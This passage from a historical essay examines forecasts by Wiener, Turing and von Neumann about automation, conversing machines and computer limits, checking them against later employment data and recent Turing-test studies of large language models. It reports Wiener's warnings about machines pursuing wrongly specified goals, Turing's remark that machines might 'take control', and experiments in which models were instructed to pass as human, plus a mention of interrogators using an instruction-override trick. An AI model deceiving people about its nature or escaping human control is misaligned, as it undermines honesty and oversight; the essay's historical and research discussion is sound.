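In the revised edition of 1954, Wiener left the estimate of ten to twenty years unchanged, so a reader counting from publication would have arrived at 1964–1974 instead of the first edition's 1960–1970. He also added a more hopeful ending. He had attended two large meetings with business managers, found many of them aware of the social dangers, and no longer felt "as thoroughly pessimistic" as he had in 1950.

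### What the forecast had to assume

Wiener expected computers to become much cheaper. They cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, he wrote, largely because almost every one was a new design. A standard model made in batches of ten or twenty would probably cost no more than tens of thousands, and a smaller one, good enough to run a factory, a few thousand. Each machine contained many copies of the same parts, so manufacturers could mass-produce the parts even if they sold only a few dozen machines. Programming was expensive, but a factory would mostly need to pay for it once.

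A $5,000 control machine that lasted five years would cost its owner $1,000 a year, so it could pay for itself by replacing one worker who earned more than that. But the owner would also need sensors, motors, repairs and devices to do the work of a worker's hands and eyes. Wiener thought engineers had already solved the problem of sensors. He admitted that they would still have to invent some of the devices for handling the work, but thought any competent engineer could think of a dozen ways to do it.

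Very cheap machines would produce a permanent depression only if lower prices did not increase sales enough to keep the workers on and people did not find new work elsewhere, so Wiener had to assume both. The forum post quotes a counterexample from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. Suppose a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so that 30 units of labour make ten of each. If a machine halves the labour in a hot dog, the same 30 units can make fifteen of each with everyone still employed, provided some people move from making hot dogs to making buns.

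The example works only if customers want fifteen of each, workers can make buns, and bun-making still needs people. If a machine can also make the buns, and do whatever job comes next, moving between trades does not help. Wiener had something closer to this in mind, since he expected machines to take over low-level judgement in offices as well as factories.

But Wiener listed exceptions. He did not expect automatic machinery in the corner grocery or garage, where the business was too small to pay for it or the work too varied. He thought farm labourers were partly protected by the weather, the variety of crops and the amount of ground they covered. Plenty of people of average ability work in shops, garages and fields, so on Wiener's own account they would still have something to sell. To keep his conclusion, he would have had to argue that displaced factory workers would crowd into these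 trades and drive the pay below a living wage, but he did not.

A depression could follow if factories dismissed workers faster than other employers hired them, even if everyone eventually found work. Wiener allowed for this when he called the worst period "transitional", and he thought the long-run result might be more leisure. The depression forecast is easier to defend than the claim that the average person will have nothing to sell, because a few bad years would be enough to make it true.

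### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

By the end of the 1950s Wiener worried more about the people in charge of the machines than about the workers. He lectured on the subject in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began the paper by rejecting the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, a cruder version of Lovelace's statement about the Analytical Engine.

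Wiener's evidence was a draughts-playing program from IBM. A simple game-playing program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as the pieces it would win and the mobility it would gain, each multiplied by a fixed weight. A learning program also reviews past games and changes the weights to those that would have best fitted the wins. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it. He called this originality, even though the programmer had chosen the list of factors.

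Wiener granted that people can eventually understand any machine they build, but they might understand it too late. A machine might act on its data so fast that its operators do not know when to turn it off, just as a driver who reacts too slowly may hit a wall before the brakes take effect. This is dangerous if the operators have also given the machine the wrong goal. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. More seriously, an army might train a machine on war games because there are too few real wars to train it on. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine could win on points and destroy the country.

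Wiener compared this to W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He had already used the story in the 1949 essay, a page of which Freethink reproduces in *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*. He advised us to "be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really want.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's draughts program, replied in *Science* that September. According to Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and, apart from the occasional malfunction, produces only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer has specified. He argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an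 illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

Samuel was right about how his program worked. He had written the rule for changing the weights, and the program followed it. But he had not chosen the final weights, and he could not have predicted every move they produced. He had put in everything that came out in the sense that he wrote the instructions, but he had not foreseen a great deal of it. The last part of his reply is weaker, because plenty of scientists and philosophers accept that human action has mechanical causes, and he gave no argument against them in that passage.

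Samuel's main point also does not answer most of Wiener's warning. The bottle factory has no will of its own, and ruins its owner by doing exactly what he asked. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener described the danger as "essentially intellectual laziness", meaning laziness in people. Samuel's objection works better against another passage in the *Science* article, in which Wiener compares machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters. Those slaves had wishes of their own, and the draughts program gives no evidence that a machine would.

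Samuel also had a practical reply to Wiener that did not depend on a theory of the will. An owner who fears unsaleable bottles can program the factory to stop when the warehouse is full. Wiener had recommended something similar in 1950 for chemical plants, where engineers could work out emergency procedures in advance and leave the machine to follow them faster than any person could. Such safeguards deal with dangers people foresee, but they do not help when a goal turns out to be wrong in a way nobody thought of, which worried Wiener most.

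### Employment after 1950

Samuel returned to the subject two decades later, when P. R. Masani, the editor of Wiener's collected works, asked him to comment on a 1952 paper by Wiener. In his drafts, Samuel (1981) judged that Wiener had been "rather far from the mark". Like most people in the early 1950s, Wiener had underestimated how hard it was to connect a computer to the physical world, and how much even menial factory jobs depend on sight. Factories were still not fully automatic in 1981, seven years after the later version of Wiener's deadline.

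Computers had spread fastest in information processing, although Wiener's 1952 paper had denied that machines would soon replace file clerks and librarians without human help. (He had been bolder in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, where he expected machines to do most of a factory's clerical work.) Samuel thought computers would have displaced more office workers than factory workers but for an "insatiable demand for data processing". Bush had assumed such a demand in 1945, and his assumption had held up better than Wiener's. Samuel called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", though in another draft he wrote that Wiener's assessment of the automatic factory's effect on society was still valid.

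In the preface to *God & Golem, Inc.*, written in the 1960s, Wiener described unemployment from automation as "no longer conjectural". Commentary's *Automation and the State* offers some support for this, citing a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that technology eliminated more than one million American manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959. Those who disputed the damage replied that employment outside farming had grown by 4.3 million between 1957 and 1963.

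*Commentary* attributed 46 per cent of that job growth to direct hiring by federal, state and local governments, and another 19 per cent to government purchases. Nonprofit institutions accounted for 16 per cent and part-time jobs from private demand for 14 per cent, which leaves about 5 per cent, or some 200,000 jobs, for full-time work in the rest of the economy. The total still counts against Wiener's forecast of a depression, since the jobs paid wages. But it is weaker evidence that private employers would have replaced the lost jobs without government spending, and Wiener's forecast was about an economy left to private industry.

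Wiener's forecast looks worse over a longer period. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* puts American unemployment at around 6 per cent when Wiener was writing and around 7 per cent in later decades, compared with about 20 per cent in the Great Depression. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and one commenter preferred the share of men in the labour force, which fell from 87.5 per cent in 1950 to about 70 per cent. The author replied that men were also living longer after retirement and staying in education longer, while the share of women in the labour force had risen by about 25 percentage points. Automation may have contributed to the fall among men, but these figures cannot show by how much.

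Another commenter argued that Wiener had not been refuted, because he was describing a completed revolution in which machines had devalued mental work, and so far they had mostly devalued manual work. That is a fair defence of the sentence in *Cybernetics*, which gives no date, but not of the letter to Reuther or the estimate of 1950, which both give one.

The jobs that survived also don't fit Wiener's ranking well. He expected machines to replace people of average ability or less, but not the highly skilled. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* describes a job market with growth at the high and low ends, in fields such as finance and food service, and fewer jobs in between. Food service is not highly skilled work by Wiener's standards, yet employers kept paying people to do it. He was right that routine work was at risk, but some low-paid jobs are not routine enough for a machine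 to do.

In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to artificial intelligence was 19 per cent below that of their peers. If beginners get more of the routine work, this bears directly on Wiener's claim that machines would devalue routine decisions. However, a hiring slump for other reasons could hit the same occupations. The gap also does not mean that 19 per cent of these workers lost their jobs. If the two groups started level and the comparison group then grew by 10 per cent, the exposed group would be down by about 11 per cent. As its title indicates, the paper did not find widespread displacement, so it does not support Wiener's forecast of a depression or his claim that the average person would have nothing to sell.

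## Turing's calculation for a conversing machine, 1947 to 1952

Wiener expected computers to take over routine decisions. Over the same few years, Alan Turing predicted that a computer would hold a typed conversation well enough to pass for a person, and he estimated how much memory and programming this would take.

### From chess to conversation

Turing began with chess, asking in a February 1946 design for a computer whether a machine could play it, according to Gonçalves's *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024). A year later he gave a lecture on the new machines to the London Mathematical Society, which John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, later called the first scientific discussion of human-level machine intelligence. In a 1948 report, Turing wrote that learning a language would be the most impressive thing for a machine to do, because it was the most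 human. But he thought it depended too much on sense organs and movement to be practical, so he stayed with chess.

Turing had more critics by the end of 1949. Douglas Hartree had been objecting to the phrase "electronic brain" since 1946, and in June 1949 he published a book that supported his case with Lovelace's sentence about the Analytical Engine. That month Geoffrey Jefferson gave the lecture in which he asked for a sonnet written from feeling. Turing told *The Times* that he would not draw the line even at sonnets, though "a sonnet written by a machine will be better appreciated by another machine". He also said that the Manchester research would investigate how far the machine could think for itself. According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, this was not the laboratory's official purpose.

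Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher at Manchester, helped organise a seminar on minds and machines that October. He thought a machine could play routine chess only because people can specify the rules, so chess was poor evidence of intelligence. Nobody can specify the rules of good conversation that way. Gonçalves argues that Turing switched to conversation as a concession to Polanyi and to Jefferson, who had called speech the distinguishing feature of human intelligence.

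### The forecast of 1950

The imitation game starts as a party game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who questions them by teleprinter to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part. Later in the paper, the machine plays against a man instead of a woman.

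The interrogator can ask about almost anything. In one of Turing's examples, the witness refuses to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge. In another, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not comment on the error, but he later explains that a machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic because its accuracy would otherwise reveal it.

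His forecast has four parts:

- **Date:** people would be able to program computers to play the game well in about fifty years, or around 2000.
- **Memory:** the computers would have a storage capacity of about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes.
- **Questioning:** an average interrogator would have five minutes.
- **Result:** the interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine and the person correctly.

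An interrogator who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so Turing was predicting that people would still do noticeably better than chance. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on machines that imitate particular people, points out that the 70 per cent figure is part of Turing's prediction about machines in 2000, not the pass mark for his test. The test compares the interrogator's mistakes with those made in the game between a man and a woman.

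Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This forecast concerns language and educated opinion, so it could be wrong even if the machines did everything he expected.

### Storage, speed and labour

Turing based the memory figure on the brain. Estimates of its storage capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, and he preferred the low end. (Von Neumann later gave a much higher figure.) He thought that people used only a very small fraction of this capacity for the higher types of thinking, and most of the rest to keep visual impressions. He would therefore be surprised if the game required more than 10⁹ bits, at least against a blind man. That is a tenth of the lowest estimate for the brain, and half the capacity he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

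Nobody had measured the brain's capacity, and published estimates differed by a factor of 100,000. A tenth of the highest estimate would have given Turing 10¹⁴ bits. His own figure was about 5,700 times the capacity of the Manchester machine. To reach it in fifty years, engineers would have to double storage about every four years. He thought ten million bits was already practicable with the techniques of 1950. This part of the forecast did not depend on engineering progress accelerating.

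Turing thought computers probably did not need to be any faster. The parts comparable to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he hoped this margin would cover losses of speed elsewhere.

That left the programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that sixty people could fill the store in fifty years:

60 workers × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

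The total assumes that the sixty programmers work every day of the year and that, as Turing put it, nothing goes into the wastepaper basket. At 250 working days a year they would write 750 million digits, about three-quarters of the target. Sixty programmers were not many for a national project, but nobody knew what they should write. Turing concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable."

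### A machine that learns like a child

Turing proposed writing a much smaller program and teaching it. He reasoned that an adult's mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Then programmers would only have to write the mechanism, and teaching would fill the rest of the machine's memory.

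Turing did not expect anyone to get the child program right at the first attempt. He compared the search for a good one to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He thought the search should be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a change to correct it instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

The teacher could use rewards and punishments. A reward would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment less likely. But Turing saw that this would be very slow, because each of these signals carries at most one bit of information. At one signal a second, day and night, it would take about 32 years to supply 10⁹ bits. He therefore wanted to use rewards and punishments to teach the machine to obey orders in a symbolic language, then give most of its lessons in that language.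 He had tried to teach one such machine, but admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing proposed a memory that listed everything anyone had told the machine and every move it had made, with indexes for finding similar situations. When the machine had to choose, it would look up what it had done before and whether the result was good or bad, and at first it might simply take a majority vote. A schoolmaster would teach it using one key for pleasure and another for pain. He would not know in detail how the machine worked, and the mechanic who built it would have no part in the lessons. Otherwise the mechanic could choose lessons that built up a structure he had planned in advance, which Turing thought was almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine.

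Turing offered the child machine as a research plan, but wrote that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views. He said the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

### Replies to Hartree and Lovelace

Much of the 1950 paper answers objections. Hartree had quoted Lovelace but added that machines which learn might be possible in principle. Turing agreed with him and pointed out that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated a learning machine, though neither Lovelace nor Babbage had any reason to claim this.

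Turing admitted that machines surprised him mostly because he had calculated carelessly. Critics could blame him for the surprise instead of crediting the machine, so he also attacked the assumption that a person who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Elsewhere in the paper he described his program on the Manchester computer, which used only 1,000 units of storage. Given any sixteen-figure number, it returned another number within two seconds, and Turing defied anyone to predict from these results what it would return for untried numbers.

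The disagreement continued on the radio in May 1951. As Jones records, Hartree told listeners that even when a machine modifies its own instructions, it follows the programmer "literally and blindly and without thinking". Newman thought people should treat Lovelace's statement with "some reserve", because it was easy to write a program whose course its author could not predict. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, his talk in the series, Turing accepted that Lovelace had described very well how people were using computers. But he distinguished what people order a machine to do from what they know it will do. A gardener can grow a plant from seed without understanding germination. If a program did something interesting that nobody had expected, he would say the machine had originated something.

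Turing's number program is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a programmer must foresee every result. Hartree could still answer that being unpredictable is not the same as thinking, since nobody would call the program intelligent. Their real disagreement was about a learning program that nobody had yet written.

### Replies to Jefferson

Turing replied that Jefferson's demand for real feeling, taken to the extreme, means that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. He added that the same applies to other people, but that instead of arguing about each other's minds, people usually follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

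Turing suggested an oral examination for the author of a sonnet. In his example, the sonnet begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The author replies that it wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would, but nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the author explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could sustain such answers "an easy contrivance".

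The example shows that conversation can reveal a good deal about understanding, but it does not show that the machine feels anything. Jefferson could also accept that other people have minds without accepting that a machine does, because other people have brains like his own. Turing granted that there was some mystery about consciousness, but did not think anyone had to solve it before finding out how well a machine could converse.

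Jefferson also argued that nerve impulses are partly chemical and depend on continuous quantities, unlike the separate states of a digital computer. Turing answered with the example of the differential analyser, a continuous machine that gives slightly inexact results. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would answer if asked for the value of pi, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with 3.14 the most likely. An interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

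### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent and sufficiently powerful system of logic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing preferred his own related result because it is directly about machines. Suppose a machine M answers yes-or-no questions. An engineer builds a second machine, D, which works out how M would answer "Will D ever say yes?" and does the opposite. If M would answer no, D says yes, and if M would answer yes, D never does, so M is wrong either way. If M never answers, D never says yes, so M has failed to give the correct answer, which is no.

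People who can see this may feel cleverer than M, and Polanyi had made a similar argument at the Manchester seminar. Turing's short answer was that nobody had proved that human minds are free from similar limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that beating M means beating only one machine, since another might answer the question correctly.

Turing conceded more in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, where he accepted that any such machine would fail on some cases a mathematician could settle. But he thought mathematicians' ability to find entirely new methods made mistakes unavoidable, so a machine that imitated them would have to make mistakes too. The theorem limits what a machine can do if it must never be wrong, and Turing did not want to build that kind of machine. The objection is also hard to use in the imitation game, because the interrogator would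 need a complete description of the machine's program and the human witness would have to answer the resulting question correctly.

Turing was less careful about telepathy, calling the statistical evidence for it "overwhelming". He suggested putting the players in a "telepathy-proof room" so that an interrogator could not use telepathy to identify the machine.

### Machines in control, and a wait of a hundred years

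In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing asked his listeners to assume for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. Once people had the method, he thought it would not take long for the machines "to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could improve their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and compared this to Butler's *Erewhon*.

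Turing did not explain why cleverer machines would end up in control. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* he had said that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, though they would still feel humiliated as a species. He had also said that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

Turing returned to conversation in January 1952, in a BBC discussion with Newman, Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports that he expected it to take "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance in the test with, in Newman's phrase, "no questions barred". She therefore calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test by about 2000. His estimates were for different levels of performance:

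| When | What the machine must do | Turing's date |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Hold an average interrogator to 70 per cent after five minutes | About 2000 |
| May 1951 | Make it "extremely difficult to guess" whether a person is answering | End of the century |
| January 1952 | Stand a chance with no questions barred | 2052 or later |

Turing's 1950 and 1952 dates are compatible because he expected an easier result by 2000 and a harder one at least fifty years later. A machine that fools three interrogators in ten after five minutes might still fail every time against a determined person with no time limit. The 1952 phrase "no questions barred" cannot be the whole difference between the two tests, because the 1950 game also allowed questions on nearly any subject.

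The radio talk of May 1951 is harder to reconcile with Turing's other forecasts. "Extremely difficult to guess" is a higher standard than 70 per cent, and Turing thought that a machine would probably reach it by 2000. Eight months after the talk, he was apparently more cautious. In a letter of about June 1951 that Gonçalves prints, he told the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley that imitating a brain would probably take immensely more storage than anyone had, "and possibly more than we shall ever have". So he may have changed his mind, though the letter is about calculating how nerve cells behave, which could require much more storage than conversation.

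The discussion also covered a machine that understands nothing and looks up a stored reply to every possible question. According to IEEE Spectrum, Newman and Turing thought such a search might take thousands of millions of years. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible messages of a hundred characters. Most are gibberish, but there would still be far too many sensible ones to store.

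### Did Turing expect anyone to run the test?

Gonçalves reads the imitation game as a thought experiment. He finds four versions of it in Turing's 1950 paper: a man imitates a woman, a machine imitates a woman, a machine imitates another machine, and a machine imitates a man. The physicist Ernst Mach described thought experiments as gradually varying the conditions. Someone who imagines a stone falling from greater and greater heights, up to the distance of the Moon, has no reason to think that it stops falling at some point, and may come to see the Moon as a falling stone. On Gonçalves's reading, Turing used two cases that everyone could accept, a man passing as a woman and one machine copying another, to make the other two easier to imagine.

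Gonçalves also finds irony in Turing's choice of a woman for the game. Jefferson had argued that sex hormones produce behaviour no machine could copy, and had joked that a real tortoise would find a mechanical one "a disappointing mate". Turing's game puts a real woman beside the impostor to test whether a machine without hormones could pass. His friend Robin Gandy remembered him reading parts of the paper aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle, and thought he meant the paper as propaganda to make people take intelligent machines seriously. Gonçalves therefore takes the 70 per cent figure as a rough way of describing a future in which people talk about thinking machines as a matter of course.

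If Turing wrote to persuade people, that would explain why he left so many details open, such as the number of interrogators. But he could still have believed his numbers. He worked out the storage and labour the machine would need, and he repeated the end-of-century date on the radio in a much plainer style.

Gonçalves goes further and argues that nobody has ever run a real Turing test because, in his view, the machine must pick up human failings from experience rather than special preparation. He relies on Turing's warning about a mechanic who plans the lessons. Turing's other remarks count against such a strict rule. In 1950 Turing expected the machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, and in the 1952 broadcast, as IEEE Spectrum quotes him, he permitted "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like".

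### The test from 2014 to 2026

In 2014, news reports claimed that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. IEEE Spectrum rejects the claim as media hype. The disguise excused the program's poor English and gaps in knowledge, so judges learned less from its failures than if it had posed as an adult native speaker.

The results changed with large language models, which learn to produce text from large amounts of writing. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model. They correctly identified their partner 68 per cent of the time overall, but only 60 per cent of the time when the partner was a model. The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a similar public game in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, and people took the best version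 of OpenAI's GPT-4 for human 49.7 per cent of the time. The figure was 54 per cent in the five-minute conversations of Jones and Bergen (2024), *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. Real people were judged human more often, 66 per cent of the time in the first study and 67 per cent in the second.

In these two-party tests, the interrogator talks to one partner and has nobody to compare it with. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, put a person and a machine side by side, as Turing had. They recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with both on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games.

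They tested GPT-4.5 from OpenAI and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two sets of instructions. The basic set told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona set also told it to write as a quiet 19-year-old who liked internet culture, used slang and mostly replied in fewer than five words. For comparison, they included GPT-4o with the basic instructions and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. With the persona, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games and LLaMa in 56 per cent. Turing stated his forecast in terms of how often interrogators would be right, which works out as follows:

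| Machine | Students right | Prolific workers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 31% | 24% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 72% | 58% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic | 74% | 53% |
| ELIZA | 82% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, basic | 83% | 75% |

Both models easily met Turing's 70 per cent figure when they used the persona. Without it, they met the figure among the Prolific workers and narrowly missed it among the students. The forecast came true about 25 years late by the three-party test, and a couple of years earlier than that by the two-party results.

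However, ELIZA also came close to Turing's 70 per cent. Prolific workers identified the human correctly in 53 of their 73 games against it, and two more wins would have brought it within his figure. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect from a modern AI. The result shows that 70 per cent is a low standard when ordinary people have five minutes, though ELIZA might not have done as well in 2000, when people would not have had the same expectations.

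GPT-4.5's result is much stronger than the forecast required, because interrogators chose it as the human more often than they chose the real person. Guessing cannot explain this, and neither can inattention, since the same people usually identified ELIZA as a machine. Jones and Bergen did not run the original game between a man and a woman, so they could not make the comparison in Turing's first question and used 50 per cent as the standard instead.

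The median conversation was only eight messages long. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most accurate when they said something strange or tried a standard trick for making a model ignore its instructions, but few did. Turing's examination about the sonnet was much more probing. Jones and Bergen suggest longer tests, expert interrogators and rewards for getting the answer right.

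The need for a persona is a less serious objection. Jones and Bergen argue that developers could train the same behaviour into a model, and that people wrote ELIZA's rules too. But a persona that uses very few words makes the test easier to pass, because it gives the interrogator little evidence to judge by.

The Prolific study replicated the student one, but most later work has changed the test instead of repeating it. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that simple versions are too easy and proposes one with strong incentives for both interrogators and human witnesses. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes a test that mixes several people with several models, partly because the usual version covers so little of how people talk. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants tried to tell real group discussions from generated ones, and length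 had no significant effect on their success. Because they read the conversations and did not ask questions, the result is weak evidence about longer interrogations. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment to test automated judges, so it provides no independent result about people.

None of these experiments meets the conditions of the 1952 estimate, and no one could call that estimate too early before 2052. Turing's forecast about language has only partly come true. People now discuss whether machines think without sounding absurd, but Jones and Bergen still call the link between the test and intelligence the most controversial question about the test, and anyone who says that a machine thinks can expect to be contradicted.

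### Checking the storage and speed estimates

LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they take up

405 × 10⁹ × 16 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹² bits

This is about 6,500 times Turing's figure of 10⁹, or the storage capacity of 37 million Manchester machines. At 8 bits per parameter, it would still be more than 3,000 times his figure. Both totals fall within the range he gave for the whole brain.

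The comparison shows only how much storage one successful machine used, which may be more than the game requires. The model stores a great deal that a quiet 19-year-old would not know. To test Turing's estimate directly, researchers would have to run the game with a model that fits into 10⁹ bits, which allows only about 62 million parameters at 16 bits each. Computers with that much storage were ordinary by 2000, so the lack of a suitable program delayed a successful machine more than the lack of memory did. Turing had expected programming to be the main problem.

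He was much further out on speed. To produce each token, a word or piece of a word, a model of this type does roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter. The Manchester machine needed 3.36 milliseconds for the two together. Suppose that it had a big enough store, and that the store was as fast as its cathode-ray tubes:

405 × 10⁹ × 3.36 milliseconds ≈ 1.36 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 43 years per token

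An English word averages about one and a third tokens, so the Manchester machine would need about 57 years to produce one word. Four replies of five words each would take more than 1,100 years, not counting the time to process its instructions and the interrogator's questions. Jones and Bergen had their models reply at a typing speed of 0.3 seconds a character, or 1.8 seconds for a five-letter word and a space. The Manchester machine would have to be about a billion times faster to match that speed.

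Turing had compared one part of a computer with one nerve cell. But a brain has billions of nerve cells working at the same time, while the Manchester machine carried out one instruction at a time. If its parts were a thousand times faster than nerve cells, the machine could do the work of about a thousand nerve cells by taking each in turn.

Turing's estimate makes more sense for the program he had in mind, which would look up similar situations in an index. Such a program would use only a small part of its memory for each reply, whereas LLaMA uses all its parameters for every token. Turing may have been right that a program using an index would not need a faster computer, but the programs that could eventually hold a conversation worked differently.

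## Von Neumann on accelerating technology and its limits, 1948 to 1958

At the Hixon Symposium on the brain and behaviour, held in Pasadena in September 1948, von Neumann compared one part of a computer with one nerve cell and also counted the parts. Turing made the same comparison two years later, without counting the parts, and concluded that machines were probably fast enough to converse.

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann treated nerve cells and vacuum tubes as two kinds of switch. Each responds to a signal with energy from its own supply, so one response can set off several more. He knew this simplified the nerve cell, which also gives graded responses to weak signals, and that the blood carries chemical signals as well.

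### Nerve cells and vacuum tubes

A vacuum tube in a computer could switch about a million times a second. A nerve cell needed about 1/200 of a second to respond and recover, so the tube was 5,000 times as fast. Von Neumann lowered this figure to 2,000 because tubes running at top speed were rarely busy all the time. But a tube took up about a billion times as much space as a nerve cell and used about a billion times as much energy. Since it was only somewhat more than a thousand times as fast, he called the tube about a million times less efficient.

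The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch also estimated that nerve cells work at about a thousandth of the speed of vacuum tubes. He said they sometimes conduct 200 pulses a second but usually average closer to 20.

Von Neumann attributed the difference in size between a tube and a nerve cell to one distance in each. In a tube, the gap where the grid controls the flow of electrons is about a millimetre deep. He took the corresponding part of a nerve cell to be its membrane, which he thought was about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, or somewhat less. A ratio of 1,000 in length gives a ratio of 1,000³, or a billion, in volume. But the membrane is about 8 millionths of a millimetre thick, which by the same reasoning would make a tube about two million billion times as large as a nerve cell. His ratio of a billion may still be roughly right, but his reasoning does not explain it.

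ENIAC had about 20,000 switching parts, and von Neumann put the number of nerve cells in the central nervous system at around 10¹⁰, give or take a factor of ten. (Modern counts of about 86 billion for the brain fall just inside his range.) Suppose that every part works at full speed:

ENIAC: 20,000 × 1,000,000 = 2 × 10¹⁰ switchings a second

Brain: 10¹⁰ × 200 = 2 × 10¹² switchings a second

The brain does a hundred times as much switching with parts that are 5,000 times slower.

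### Three limits on the size of machines

Von Neumann thought computers were unlikely to exceed 10,000 switching parts, or perhaps a few times that number, "as long as the present techniques and philosophy are employed".

His first reason was the size of the parts, which made ENIAC weigh 30 tons and use 150 kilowatts. Engineers could not make tubes much smaller because only a vacuum separated the pieces of metal inside them. If the pieces were too close, vibration could make them touch and the current could solder them together. An injured nerve membrane, by contrast, usually repairs itself.

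His second reason was reliability. In a radio or a television, one error among millions of steps hardly matters. In a computer, von Neumann estimated, nearly 30 per cent of the steps could each ruin the whole result. He thought a typical problem might take 10¹² operations, while telephone engineers called a relay excellent if it failed once in 10⁹. A machine with that failure rate would make about

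10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 1,000 errors

before it finished. For a 90 per cent chance of no errors at all, the failure rate would have to be about one in 10¹³.

The third limit was intellectual. Formal logic deals only with whether someone can reach a result in a finite number of steps, however many that takes. A computer has to finish in a reasonable time, with parts that occasionally fail. Von Neumann wanted a new theory that would account for the number of steps and the possibility of failure, and he expected it to resemble thermodynamics more than existing logic.

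The limit on size held for about as long as computers used vacuum tubes. The American air force installed the largest vacuum-tube computers, with about 50,000 tubes each, in its air-defence network in the late 1950s. Transistors then replaced tubes, which von Neumann had thought possible but not imminent. Nvidia's H100 processor of 2022 has 80 billion transistors, eight times his figure for the number of nerve cells in the nervous system.

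### The least energy a switch can use

Von Neumann also asked how far engineers could improve on the vacuum tube before physics stopped them. He discussed this in lectures of 1949, which his colleague Arthur Burks edited and published in 1966 in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. When a switch settles on one of two equally likely states, it removes one bit of uncertainty, and the laws of heat require it to give off some energy in exchange. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature above absolute zero and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, that is

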